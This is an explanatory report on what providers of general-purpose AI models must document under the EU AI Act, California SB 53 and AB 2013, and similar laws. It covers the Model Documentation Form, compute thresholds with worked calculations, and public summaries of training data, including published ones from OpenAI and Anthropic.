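# Technical documentation of general-purpose AI models: what providers must record, how it is kept current and how it can be checked

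## What model documentation is and who it is for

Model documentation is the written record of what an AI model is, how its developer built and tested it, what it does well and where it fails. Developers began to publish such records voluntarily in the late 2010s. The European Union and California now legally require parts of this record from developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

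A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants may have no language model of its own. It pays another firm for access to one, sends each application to that firm's servers with instructions, and gets back a score and a short explanation. The company can test the tool on sample applications, but only the model's maker can tell it whether the model was trained on years of skewed hiring records, or whether the samples were already in the training data, in which case good test results mean little.

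The EU's AI Act requires the model's maker to hand over some of this information. The minimum list, on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, licence, maximum input size, and the type and origin of its training data. The company making the hiring tool would probably start with the acceptable use policy, since that may rule out employment decisions. It also needs the information for its own technical documentation. The Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk systems, and their makers must write such documentation once the rules for high-risk systems apply. The European Commission's *Annex IV* text requires it to cover the tool's intended purpose and how the tool interacts with other software, including other AI systems.

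Annex XII does not list test results, so nothing on the list obliges the maker to report whether the model scores men's and women's applications alike. The company would have to rely on a more general clause on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which entitles it to information that gives "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

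The first model cards mainly reported test results for different groups of people. They grew out of an idea borrowed from electronics, where every capacitor comes with a datasheet of its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed similar datasheets for the data that developers use to train and test models. One of its reasons was a hiring system that Amazon cancelled because the system amplified the gender bias of the tech industry.

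The datasheet proposed by Gebru and colleagues consists of questions in seven groups, which roughly follow a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The dataset's creators state who funded the work, whether the people in the data consented, what the crowdworkers earned and which errors remain. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also opposed automating datasheets, because they wanted creators to think about the answers while still able to change the dataset. They state explicitly that a datasheet does not serve as proof of what a dataset contains.

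Gebru also worked on the companion proposal for trained models, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). It recommended that developers release each model with a record of one or two pages under nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are conditions under which performance may vary, such as the age of the person in a photograph, the camera or the lighting. The quantitative analyses give results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors, since a model can do well on women and on older people but badly on older women.

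Mitchell and colleagues wrote two sample cards. One describes a detector of smiles in photographs, tested on pictures of celebrities. Its false discovery rate (the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong) was much higher for older men than for other groups, and it missed a larger share of real smiles among men as a whole than among women. A single accuracy figure would have shown neither difference. The other describes two versions of a classifier of toxic comments. The first version performed badly on text with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth performed far more evenly. They took this as a reason to update the card with every release.

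"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. The paper says it is unlikely, at least in the near term, that any standard format could prevent misleading presentation of results, and it recommends outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the card.

The system card came later, as companies began to sell products that combine a model with filters, usage rules and monitoring. It is a longer report that covers the model, those safeguards and the safety tests behind them. OpenAI published an early one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and another for GPT-4 in March 2023. California's SB 53, available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows a developer to make the required disclosures in a system card or model card.

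### Why the original card fits a general-purpose model badly

The smile detector takes a photograph and returns one of two answers. Its developers could count every type of mistake, name the public dataset they tested it on, and list the uses they had in mind. All of this is harder for a model that returns free text. A summary of a contract can be wrong in ways that a table of false positives doesn't capture. Customers choose most of the tasks after release, so the entry under "intended use" becomes either very vague or very long. The groups to compare also depend on the task. The hiring company cares about applicants' sex, age and ethnicity, while the maker of a translation product cares about languages and dialects. No developer can run all of these comparisons in advance, and a card that reports a few may omit the one a customer needs.

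The entry for training data has also become harder to fill in, because many models now learn partly from the output of other models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, analysed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public repository, as of January 2026. They found that 498 had a card and 376 had fields specific to safety. Developers rarely disclosed in any standard form which other models had shaped theirs, so a company building on one cannot tell where its tendency to refuse or comply with requests came from. Many safety sections contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, without a test procedure or an observed failure. Chae and colleagues measured coverage largely by counting safety keywords, which can appear in sentences with no useful content,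 so their counts probably overstate how much safety information the cards contain.

### Models, providers and training compute

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the legal definitions. A general-purpose AI model is one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free. A downstream provider is a company that builds a model into an AI system, as the hiring company does. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the company's own examples) would not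 make the hiring company the provider of a new model.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next token over a very large body of text, and the model acquires most of its general knowledge at this stage. In post-training, the developer then uses example answers, and rewards for good answers, to make the model follow instructions and decline dangerous requests.

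Customers access the finished model in one of two main ways. With API access, the weights stay on the provider's servers and the customer's software sends requests over the internet. With open weights, anyone can download the parameters and run or alter the model on their own machines. The training data and code usually still stay private, which is why Chae and colleagues distinguish open-weight from open-source models. Both routes count as placing a model on the EU market.

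Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with one billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^23 FLOP. With 100 billion parameters and the same text, the figure is about 10^25.

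Those two numbers are the EU's thresholds. Above 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, though it allows exceptions above and below the threshold. Under the Act, a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model does not carry systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as carrying systemic risk.

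California set its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold and counting method. Both states reserve their heavier duties for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. Outsiders usually cannot, so they rely on a figure from the company even to know which rules apply to a model. From January 2027, a California state department must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, and one of the criteria is whether outside parties can verify that a model falls under them.

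### The three readers

A regulator needs enough detail to check compliance and judge risk. In the EU, that regulator is the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. National authorities can ask it to request information for them. The AI Office's version of the documentation is the fullest, covering design, training process, data, computing resources, energy use and evaluation results. *Annex XI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, ties the level of detail to the model's size and risk profile. Providers supply this version on request, and confidentiality rules protect the trade secrets in it.

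Downstream providers need documentation to make the model work in their product and to meet their own legal duties. Both purposes appear in the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025), a voluntary code that offers providers a ready-made way to comply. It is a little unclear how the information reaches downstream providers. The Commission's FAQ says that providers supply it proactively, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code's signatories publish contact details and deliver the documents within 14 days of a request.

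The public gets the least information. Mitchell and colleagues counted people affected by a model among a model card's readers and hoped they could use the card to seek remedies. An applicant whom the hiring tool rejects can read the EU's mandatory summary of training content. In California, the applicant can also read a transparency report with the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but these need not cover biased hiring, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If the provider has tested for such bias, the applicant will learn of the tests only if the provider chooses to publish them.

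### Which documents a provider may owe

The table lists only documents about particular models, but large developers must also produce company-wide safety frameworks. The Illinois row is based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, which requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.

| Document | Reader | Legal source | Models covered |
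|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Model Documentation under the Code) | AI Office, on request | AI Act, Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI | General-purpose models, as a guide above 10^23 FLOP; open-source models exempt unless they carry systemic risk |
| Information for integrating the model | Downstream providers | AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | As above, with the same exemption |
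| Summary of training content | Public | AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | General-purpose models, as a guide above 10^23 FLOP; open-source models included |
| Safety and Security Model Report | AI Office | Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| Transparency report | Public | California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations; risk summaries only from large developers |
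| Transparency report | Public | Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | Frontier models |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services; an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations; large developers only |

A large company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells it in Europe, California and New York must provide almost everything in the table, and most of the recipients cannot see what the others receive. None of these laws requires a model card or system card by name.

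### Timeline

- **2 August 2025.** The EU duties begin to apply to general-purpose models that come onto the market from this date.
- **1 January 2026.** California's SB 53 takes effect.
- **2 August 2026.** The AI Office gains the power to enforce the EU duties. The notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) also announces a channel through which downstream providers can report a model's provider for suspected breaches.
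- **1 January 2027.** New York's RAISE Act takes effect, according to the New York State Senate's statute page. Large developers must register with the state by the same day, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports. The Illinois act takes effect too, though Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of its substantive duties start only in 2028.
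- **2 August 2027.** The EU's grace period ends for models already on the market before August 2025. Until then, a company that builds its hiring tool on one of these older models may have no claim under the AI Act to the information in Annex XII.

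## What the EU record must contain, field by field

Article 53(1) of the AI Act sets two documentation duties. In the European Commission's current text, point (a) requires technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, and Annex XI lists its minimum contents. Point (b) requires information for downstream providers, with the minimum contents listed in Annex XII.

Annexes XI and XII both include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, methods of distribution, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence. Annex XII adds practical details, such as the versions of any software a customer needs. Annex XI, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers the model's development in more detail, including the reasons for the main design choices, how the provider obtained and selected its data, and how it checked them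 for bias. A second part of Annex XI, on safety testing, applies only to models with systemic risk.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change these duties. The amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, and it changes neither annex. The Commission keeps its power to update both annexes by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

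### From the Act to the Form

The annexes list what providers must document but not how much detail is enough. "Information on the data used for training" could mean one line or a thousand pages. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025), drafted by a working group under Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, specifies the detail required of companies that sign the Code. Under Measure 1.1, signatories commit to documenting at least everything in the chapter's Model Documentation Form by the time a model reaches the EU market. They can fill in the Form or keep the same information in another format.

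The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by some other adequate means that its documentation complies, as must every provider that hasn't signed. The Commission will probably judge these companies' documentation against the Form too, since it has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to comply and would need a reason to accept less from a company outside it. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the transparency chapter.

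### What the provider writes down

The *Model Documentation Form* consists of tick boxes, figures and short written answers. Crosses beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The table covers the written answers that have a recommended length.

| Written answer | Recommended words | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
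|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design of the model | 100 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intended or prohibited uses | 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suitable or unsuitable AI systems | Up to 300 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means of integration | 100 | No | No | Yes |
| Required hardware | 100 | No | No | Yes |
| Required software | 100 | No | No | Yes |
| Training process | 400 | Yes | Yes | No |
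| Reasons for training choices | 200 | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | 300 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scope and main characteristics of the data | 200 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data curation | 300 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detection of unsuitable data sources | 400 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detection of bias in the data | 200 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Method of measuring training energy | 100 | Yes | Yes | No |

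A provider that keeps to these lengths writes about 3,000 words in all. The authorities can request about 2,700 of them, and a downstream provider receives about 1,100.

**Identity and origin.** The provider gives its legal name, the model's name, the names of its public versions, and the dates of its first release anywhere and its first release in the EU. One record can cover several products, because the European Commission treats all versions a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. A product launched under a new name may therefore share an older model's EU release date, and with it the grace period that lasts until August 2027.

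The provider also supplies evidence of the model's authenticity, where it has any. For a downloadable model, this can be a secure hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. For a hosted model, the web address of the service is enough, although it doesn't show which weights are running there. Only the authorities receive this evidence, which is a little odd, since a company that downloads weights from a third-party site could use the hash to check that the file is unaltered.

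If the provider made its model by modifying other general-purpose models, it lists them under "model dependencies", which all three readers can see. Information about training on another model's output belongs in a different item, on how the provider obtained its data, and downstream providers don't receive it. The company with the hiring tool would learn which model its supplier had fine-tuned, but not which model had generated the supplier's synthetic training examples. Chae and colleagues found much the same gap in the model cards on Hugging Face.

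**Architecture, size and formats.** The Form's example answer for architecture, the basic design of the network, is "a transformer architecture". The AI Office receives the total number of parameters to at least two significant figures. National authorities and downstream providers see only a tick in one of eight bands, which run from 1–500 million to more than a trillion. Yet the European Commission's text of Annex XII includes the "number of parameters" in the minimum information for downstream providers, and a band as wide as 100–500 billion meets that requirement only if the phrase is read loosely.

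The provider ticks the kinds of input and output the model handles (text, images, audio, video) and gives a maximum size for each. The AI Office and downstream providers receive the maximum input size, but national authorities don't. The hiring company needs this figure to know how many pages of an application it can send at once.

**Distribution, licence and uses.** The authorities receive a list of every channel through which the model is available in the EU and the level of access each gives, whether to the weights or only to answers from a model on someone else's servers. They also get a link to the licence. Downstream providers get a list of the channels open to them and the type of licence, such as open source or proprietary. For the AI Office and downstream providers, the record also covers any extras the provider shares, such as training data or evaluation code.

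Everyone can see the acceptable use policy, or a statement that none exists. The provider then chooses whether to describe the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, and has the same choice for the kinds of AI system that can incorporate the model. This choice affects what the hiring company learns. A provider that lists "decision support systems" as suitable tells the company very little about ranking job applicants, and one that lists only restricted uses will mention recruitment only if recruitment is restricted.

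**Training and data.** The provider must describe the main stages of training, the techniques it used and what it optimised the model for, and give reasons for its main choices. Only the authorities can see this information.

Eight items concern the data used for training, testing and validation (checking a model during development on examples that developers hold back). All three readers see the type of data, the sources and how the data were curated, for example by removing advertisements or splitting text into tokens. The provider ticks whichever of six sources apply: web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, private synthetic data, and other collection. The remaining items go only to the authorities. They include the subjects, regions and languages that the data cover, and any methods for finding illegal content, unlawfully processed personal data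 or bias. Providers give the number of data points to at least two significant figures for the AI Office and at least one for national authorities. Some of this information also appears in the public summary of training content.

**Compute and energy.** The AI Office receives the training time in calendar days and in hardware days (one chip running for one day), while national authorities receive one of four ranges, from less than a month to more than six months. The AI Office receives training compute to at least two significant figures, and national authorities receive only the order of magnitude. The provider also explains how it worked out the compute figure. The Commission's guidelines offer two approaches, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware.

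Energy has caused the most argument. Annex XI requires providers to record the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption and allows them to base an estimate on the computing resources used. On the Form, the provider gives the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, but can write "N/A" if it cannot estimate this because it lacks critical information from a cloud or hardware company. It must then disclose what kind of information it lacks. In October 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU's Ombudsman that this exception violates the text of the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

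Before that, according to the European Ombudsman, the Commission had told the complainant that it could only judge the Code adequate or inadequate as a whole, not amend it. The complainant also wanted the Commission to approve the Code through an implementing act, so that it would apply uniformly across the EU. The Digital Omnibus has since rewritten Article 56(6), on assessing codes, which now provides for a published assessment and does not mention an implementing act. The inquiry ended in October 2026 with an appeal to the Commission, summarised in the title of the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

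Lagodinsky seems to be right about the wording of the Act. Annex XI mentions only a known figure and an estimate, and a provider that knows its training compute can nearly always make a rough estimate. The practical loss is smaller than the dispute suggests, because the Commission has committed the AI Office, in its FAQ, to making its own estimate when a provider gives none.

A larger gap is that the Form has no item for the energy a model consumes after release. The provider instead reports the number of operations for a task of its own choosing, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and the hardware it used. If two providers choose different tasks, their figures are not directly comparable. The Commission can prescribe a common method by delegated act, and Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a Commission study meant to help develop one, covering both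 training and use.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a text model with 7.3 × 10^10 parameters (73 billion) on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens (15 trillion). By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, the training compute is

6 × 7.3 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is far above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, and about two-thirds of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

The other figures depend on assumptions. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it performs about 3.5 × 10^19 a day, so the training run needs about 190,000 hardware days, or about 63 days on 3,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run consumes about 5,500 megawatt-hours. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so 100,000 tokens require about 1.5 × 10^16 operations.

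| Item | AI Office | National authority | Downstream provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.3 × 10^10 | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.5 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^13 | Nothing |
| Training time | 60 days; 2 × 10^5 hardware days | 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Training compute | 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| Training energy | 5.5 × 10^3 MWh | 5.5 × 10^3 MWh | Nothing |
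| Compute to generate 100,000 tokens | 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP | Nothing |

The downstream provider learns only the parameter band, which isn't enough to tell whether the model falls under the rules for systemic risk. Training a model with 50 to 100 billion parameters can take more or less than 10^25 floating-point operations, depending on how much text the provider used.

The national authority can estimate the parameter count more precisely than the band it is given. It sees the compute for the 100,000-token task to two significant figures, and dividing that by 2 × 100,000 gives 75 billion parameters, very close to the actual number. Its figure for training compute is less reliable, because the Form has no rule for rounding to an order of magnitude. The company in the example could reasonably drop the 6.6 and write 10^24. But 6.6 × 10^24 is closer to 10^25, so a company that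 rounds to the nearest power of ten would write 10^25, which is the systemic-risk threshold. If every company drops the leading digits, a model at 9.9 × 10^24 looks the same as one at 1.1 × 10^24.

The AI Office can check the numbers against each other. The hardware days, multiplied by a plausible speed for that type of chip, should give about the same compute as the parameters and tokens do, and a tenfold difference would stand out. Agreement proves less, since the company supplies every figure and could have calculated them all from one false number. The check also does not work for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these models, the N in the formula should be the number of parameters each token uses, but the Form has an item only for the total.

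The formula can also underestimate the compute that counts towards the EU's thresholds. According to the Commission's FAQ, a provider must add the compute it used to generate synthetic training data, unless those data are publicly accessible. Suppose 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens came from a larger model with 400 billion parameters, and the company kept them private. Generating them took about 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 4 × 10^24 operations. That brings the total to about 1.1 × 10^25, so the presumption of systemic risk now applies. The compute used to train the larger model does not count.

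### How each reader gets access

According to a note on the Form, providers should make the standard information available to downstream providers without being asked. If a downstream provider requests more, Measure 1.2 of the Code gives signatories 14 days to supply it, or longer in exceptional circumstances. The extra information must be necessary for understanding the capabilities and limitations that matter to the downstream provider's product, and for complying with the Act. The provider can still protect its trade secrets.

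The hiring company could use this route to ask whether its supplier has compared the model's scores for men and women. It has a good argument that it needs the answer, because it will have to document its own high-risk system. But the measure covers providing information and doesn't clearly oblige the supplier to run a test it has never run.

Authorities receive information from the Form only when the AI Office requests it. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only items strictly necessary for the task. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. The Code's main example is an authority examining a high-risk system that one company built on another company's model, which would include the hiring tool. The parts of a record meant for regulators can therefore go unread outside the company for years. The AI Office sent its first formal requests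 for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The public has no right to any of the Form. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of it.

### The exemption for open-source models

Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the Annex XI documentation or the Annex XII information if they meet the conditions in Article 53(2). The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The Commission's FAQ adds that the provider must not monetise the model. A licence that forbids some kinds of use or modification would probably disqualify a model, even if its weights are public.

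The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of training content. The Commission reasons that releasing a model openly does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or how the provider complied with copyright law.

The same reasoning applies to other parts of the Form, though the exemption covers them. If the company in the example released its 73-billion-parameter model under a qualifying licence, anyone could count the parameters exactly, and customers would know more about the model's size than they would have learned from the Form. But the weights don't show how much energy the training consumed, why the company chose its methods or how it looked for bias in the data, and the company would no longer have to record any of this under Article 53(1)(a). It would still need to know its training compute,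 because the exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk.

### Where a thin answer is enough

The most important omission is test results. Article 53(1)(a) explicitly includes the results of the model's evaluation in the technical documentation, but Section 1 of Annex XI does not list them and the Form has no item for them. Providers of models with systemic risk report their tests under the safety chapter of the Code. A company documenting the model in the example could complete every item on the Form without recording a single score. It might still fall short of the Act, since the annex is only a minimum, and the AI Office could request the results as additional information.

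Several other items cover methods but not results. For example, the provider describes any methods it used to address bias in the training data. "We balanced our sources by region and removed pages containing slurs" would be an answer, but it doesn't show how much text the company removed, whether the filter also caught harmless pages, or whether the finished model treats people differently. The item on unsuitable data also leaves out results, although its recommended length is one of the two longest. The hiring company has more reason than most to care about bias, but it doesn't automatically receive even the description of methods.

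The ticks for data sources don't show how much of the data came from each source. A model trained almost entirely on crawled web pages, with a few licensed books, gets the same ticks as one trained almost entirely on licensed books. The recommended length for the description of the training process is 400 words, but the Form's sample answer has fewer than 80. The sample describes a model that starts from random weights, learns to predict the next word and then trains on human preferences, which would fit many language models.

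The drafters had reasons to limit the detail. The European Commission's *Recital 101*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for "proportionate transparency measures". A form that a small company can complete in a few days is more likely to contain careful answers than one that takes months. The Act also protects trade secrets in the information for downstream providers, and the Code states that anyone who receives information from the Form must keep it confidential and secure.

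Trade secrecy explains some of the limits better than others. A rival that knew the exact numbers of parameters and tokens could estimate the cost of a training run and copy its proportions, and a downstream provider may well be a rival. It is harder to see what a company would lose by telling its customers which languages its training data cover, since California already requires developers to publish the languages of their frontier models. Secrecy is also a weak reason to keep the AI Office's version short, because the Office has a legal duty of confidentiality. Proportionality is a better reason for small providers, but the recommended lengths are the same for a start-up as for Google. The AI Office can ask a large provider for more, and Measure 1.2 requires signatories to supply any additional information the Office needs for its tasks.

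## What must be disclosed about training data

Training data is the only part of the EU's required documentation that every provider must describe to the public. Companies have long been reluctant to describe it. Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called the data "one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets".

Providers must publish a separate summary of their training data because the data affects many people outside the AI industry. An illustrator whose drawings a company copied, or someone whose forum posts it collected, has no contract with the company and can't see its Model Documentation Form. Neither can easily enforce their rights without knowing what the company used. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes both among the people the summary should help,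 along with researchers and downstream companies that want to assess how diverse the data is.

### The Commission's template

All providers must base their summary on the template attached to the notice. The summary covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not documents that a finished model looks up to answer a question, unless the model also learns from them.

| Part of the template | What the provider discloses | What it can leave out |
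|---|---|---|
| Overall data | A size band for each kind of data (text, images, audio, video), types of content, languages, latest collection date | Exact sizes, share of each source |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset, general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for which kinds of data | Names of the licensors |
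| Other private datasets | Names of those already publicly known, general description of the rest | Names that are not publicly known |
| Scraped websites | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, types of site, list of the top domains | Other domains, individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it used prompts or data from its other products, and which products | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | Names of any models on the market that generated it, information about other models | Amounts |
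| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books or answers written by paid workers | Amounts |

In the final part, providers describe how they remove illegal content and which copyright opt-outs they respect. EU law allows text and data mining of copyrighted works unless the owner has opted out, for example through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages of a website crawlers should avoid.

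The size bands are very wide. For text, they are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The 73-billion-parameter model in the previous section's example, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would be in the same band as a model trained on 150 trillion. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed exact figures, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had reduced the level of detail.

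A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same kind that the provider used. At most 33 text datasets can exceed that threshold for any one model. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens, or three million books of 100,000 tokens each. The provider would not have to name a collection of two million such books, but would still have to describe it in general terms.

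Providers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about what the 10% rule covers.

The list also covers only websites scraped by the provider or on its behalf. Many companies use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that the template treats as a public dataset. The provider names the archive but doesn't list the websites in it. A newspaper whose articles reached a model only through Common Crawl would not appear in the summary.

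If a provider trains its model further on data that changes the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is materially significant. A company that becomes the provider of a modified model describes only the data it added and names the original model. The AI Office can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a deficient summary. The Office does not check whether a provider used a particular work.

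### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems and services open to the Californian public, including many that fall far below the EU's computing-power thresholds. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists the main topics as the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, whether collection continues, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information.

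AB 2013's questions about copyright and personal information are more direct than anything in the EU template, which has no such questions about the training data as a whole. But AB 2013 has no template and no equivalent of the 3% and 10% rules, so developers largely decide how much detail to give. Authors and users learn almost nothing, for example, from OpenAI's statements in its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that it uses "data that may be protected by copyright" and that some of its data "may include personal information".

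*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reviewed the first disclosures under AB 2013 and concluded that none was specific enough to protect copyright or personal data, or to help anyone change how companies train their models. According to the paper, Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini.

### Two published summaries

The EU summaries contain more. Recent examples are OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

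| Item | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Crawler and collection dates | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Scraped domains | Categories, such as patent repositories and government resources | Categories, such as maths sites and technical documentation |
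| Commercially licensed data | "Other", with a note on partnerships | Yes |
| Users' interactions with the model | No | Yes |
| Data from other products | Yes, including ChatGPT and Codex | Yes |
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | Types of model only |
| Other sources | Data created by OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals | "Acquired physical texts" |

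Neither company lists any domains, although the template requires it. The illustrator does learn the crawlers' names, so she can search her website's logs for GPTBot or ClaudeBot and block both from now on. A logged visit would show that the crawler fetched her page, but not that the company trained a model on it. She also can't look up which of her pages were in the Common Crawl data, because neither company says which dated version of the archive it used.

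Some of the answers are puzzling. OpenAI's collection period starts in 2013, two years before the company existed, so either someone else gathered the earliest material or the date refers to something other than crawling. The two companies also seem to have read the question about user interactions differently. OpenAI disclosed that it may train on ChatGPT conversations but still answered "No" for GPT-6 Astra, presumably because those conversations were with earlier models. Anthropic answered "Yes", although its model was also only just coming onto the market. A reader who compared only the ticked boxes would wrongly conclude that only Anthropic trains on chats.

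OpenAI's summary is clearly more informative about synthetic data. Anthropic names no models, although the template requires the names of any that are on the market. Anthropic says more about languages, mentioning smaller ones such as Basque and Breton. The company with the hiring tool would find nothing in either summary about job applications or hiring records.

### How many summaries exist, and how good they are

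*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began to apply to new models. They came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria AI. The paper also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as the EU summary. It found nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

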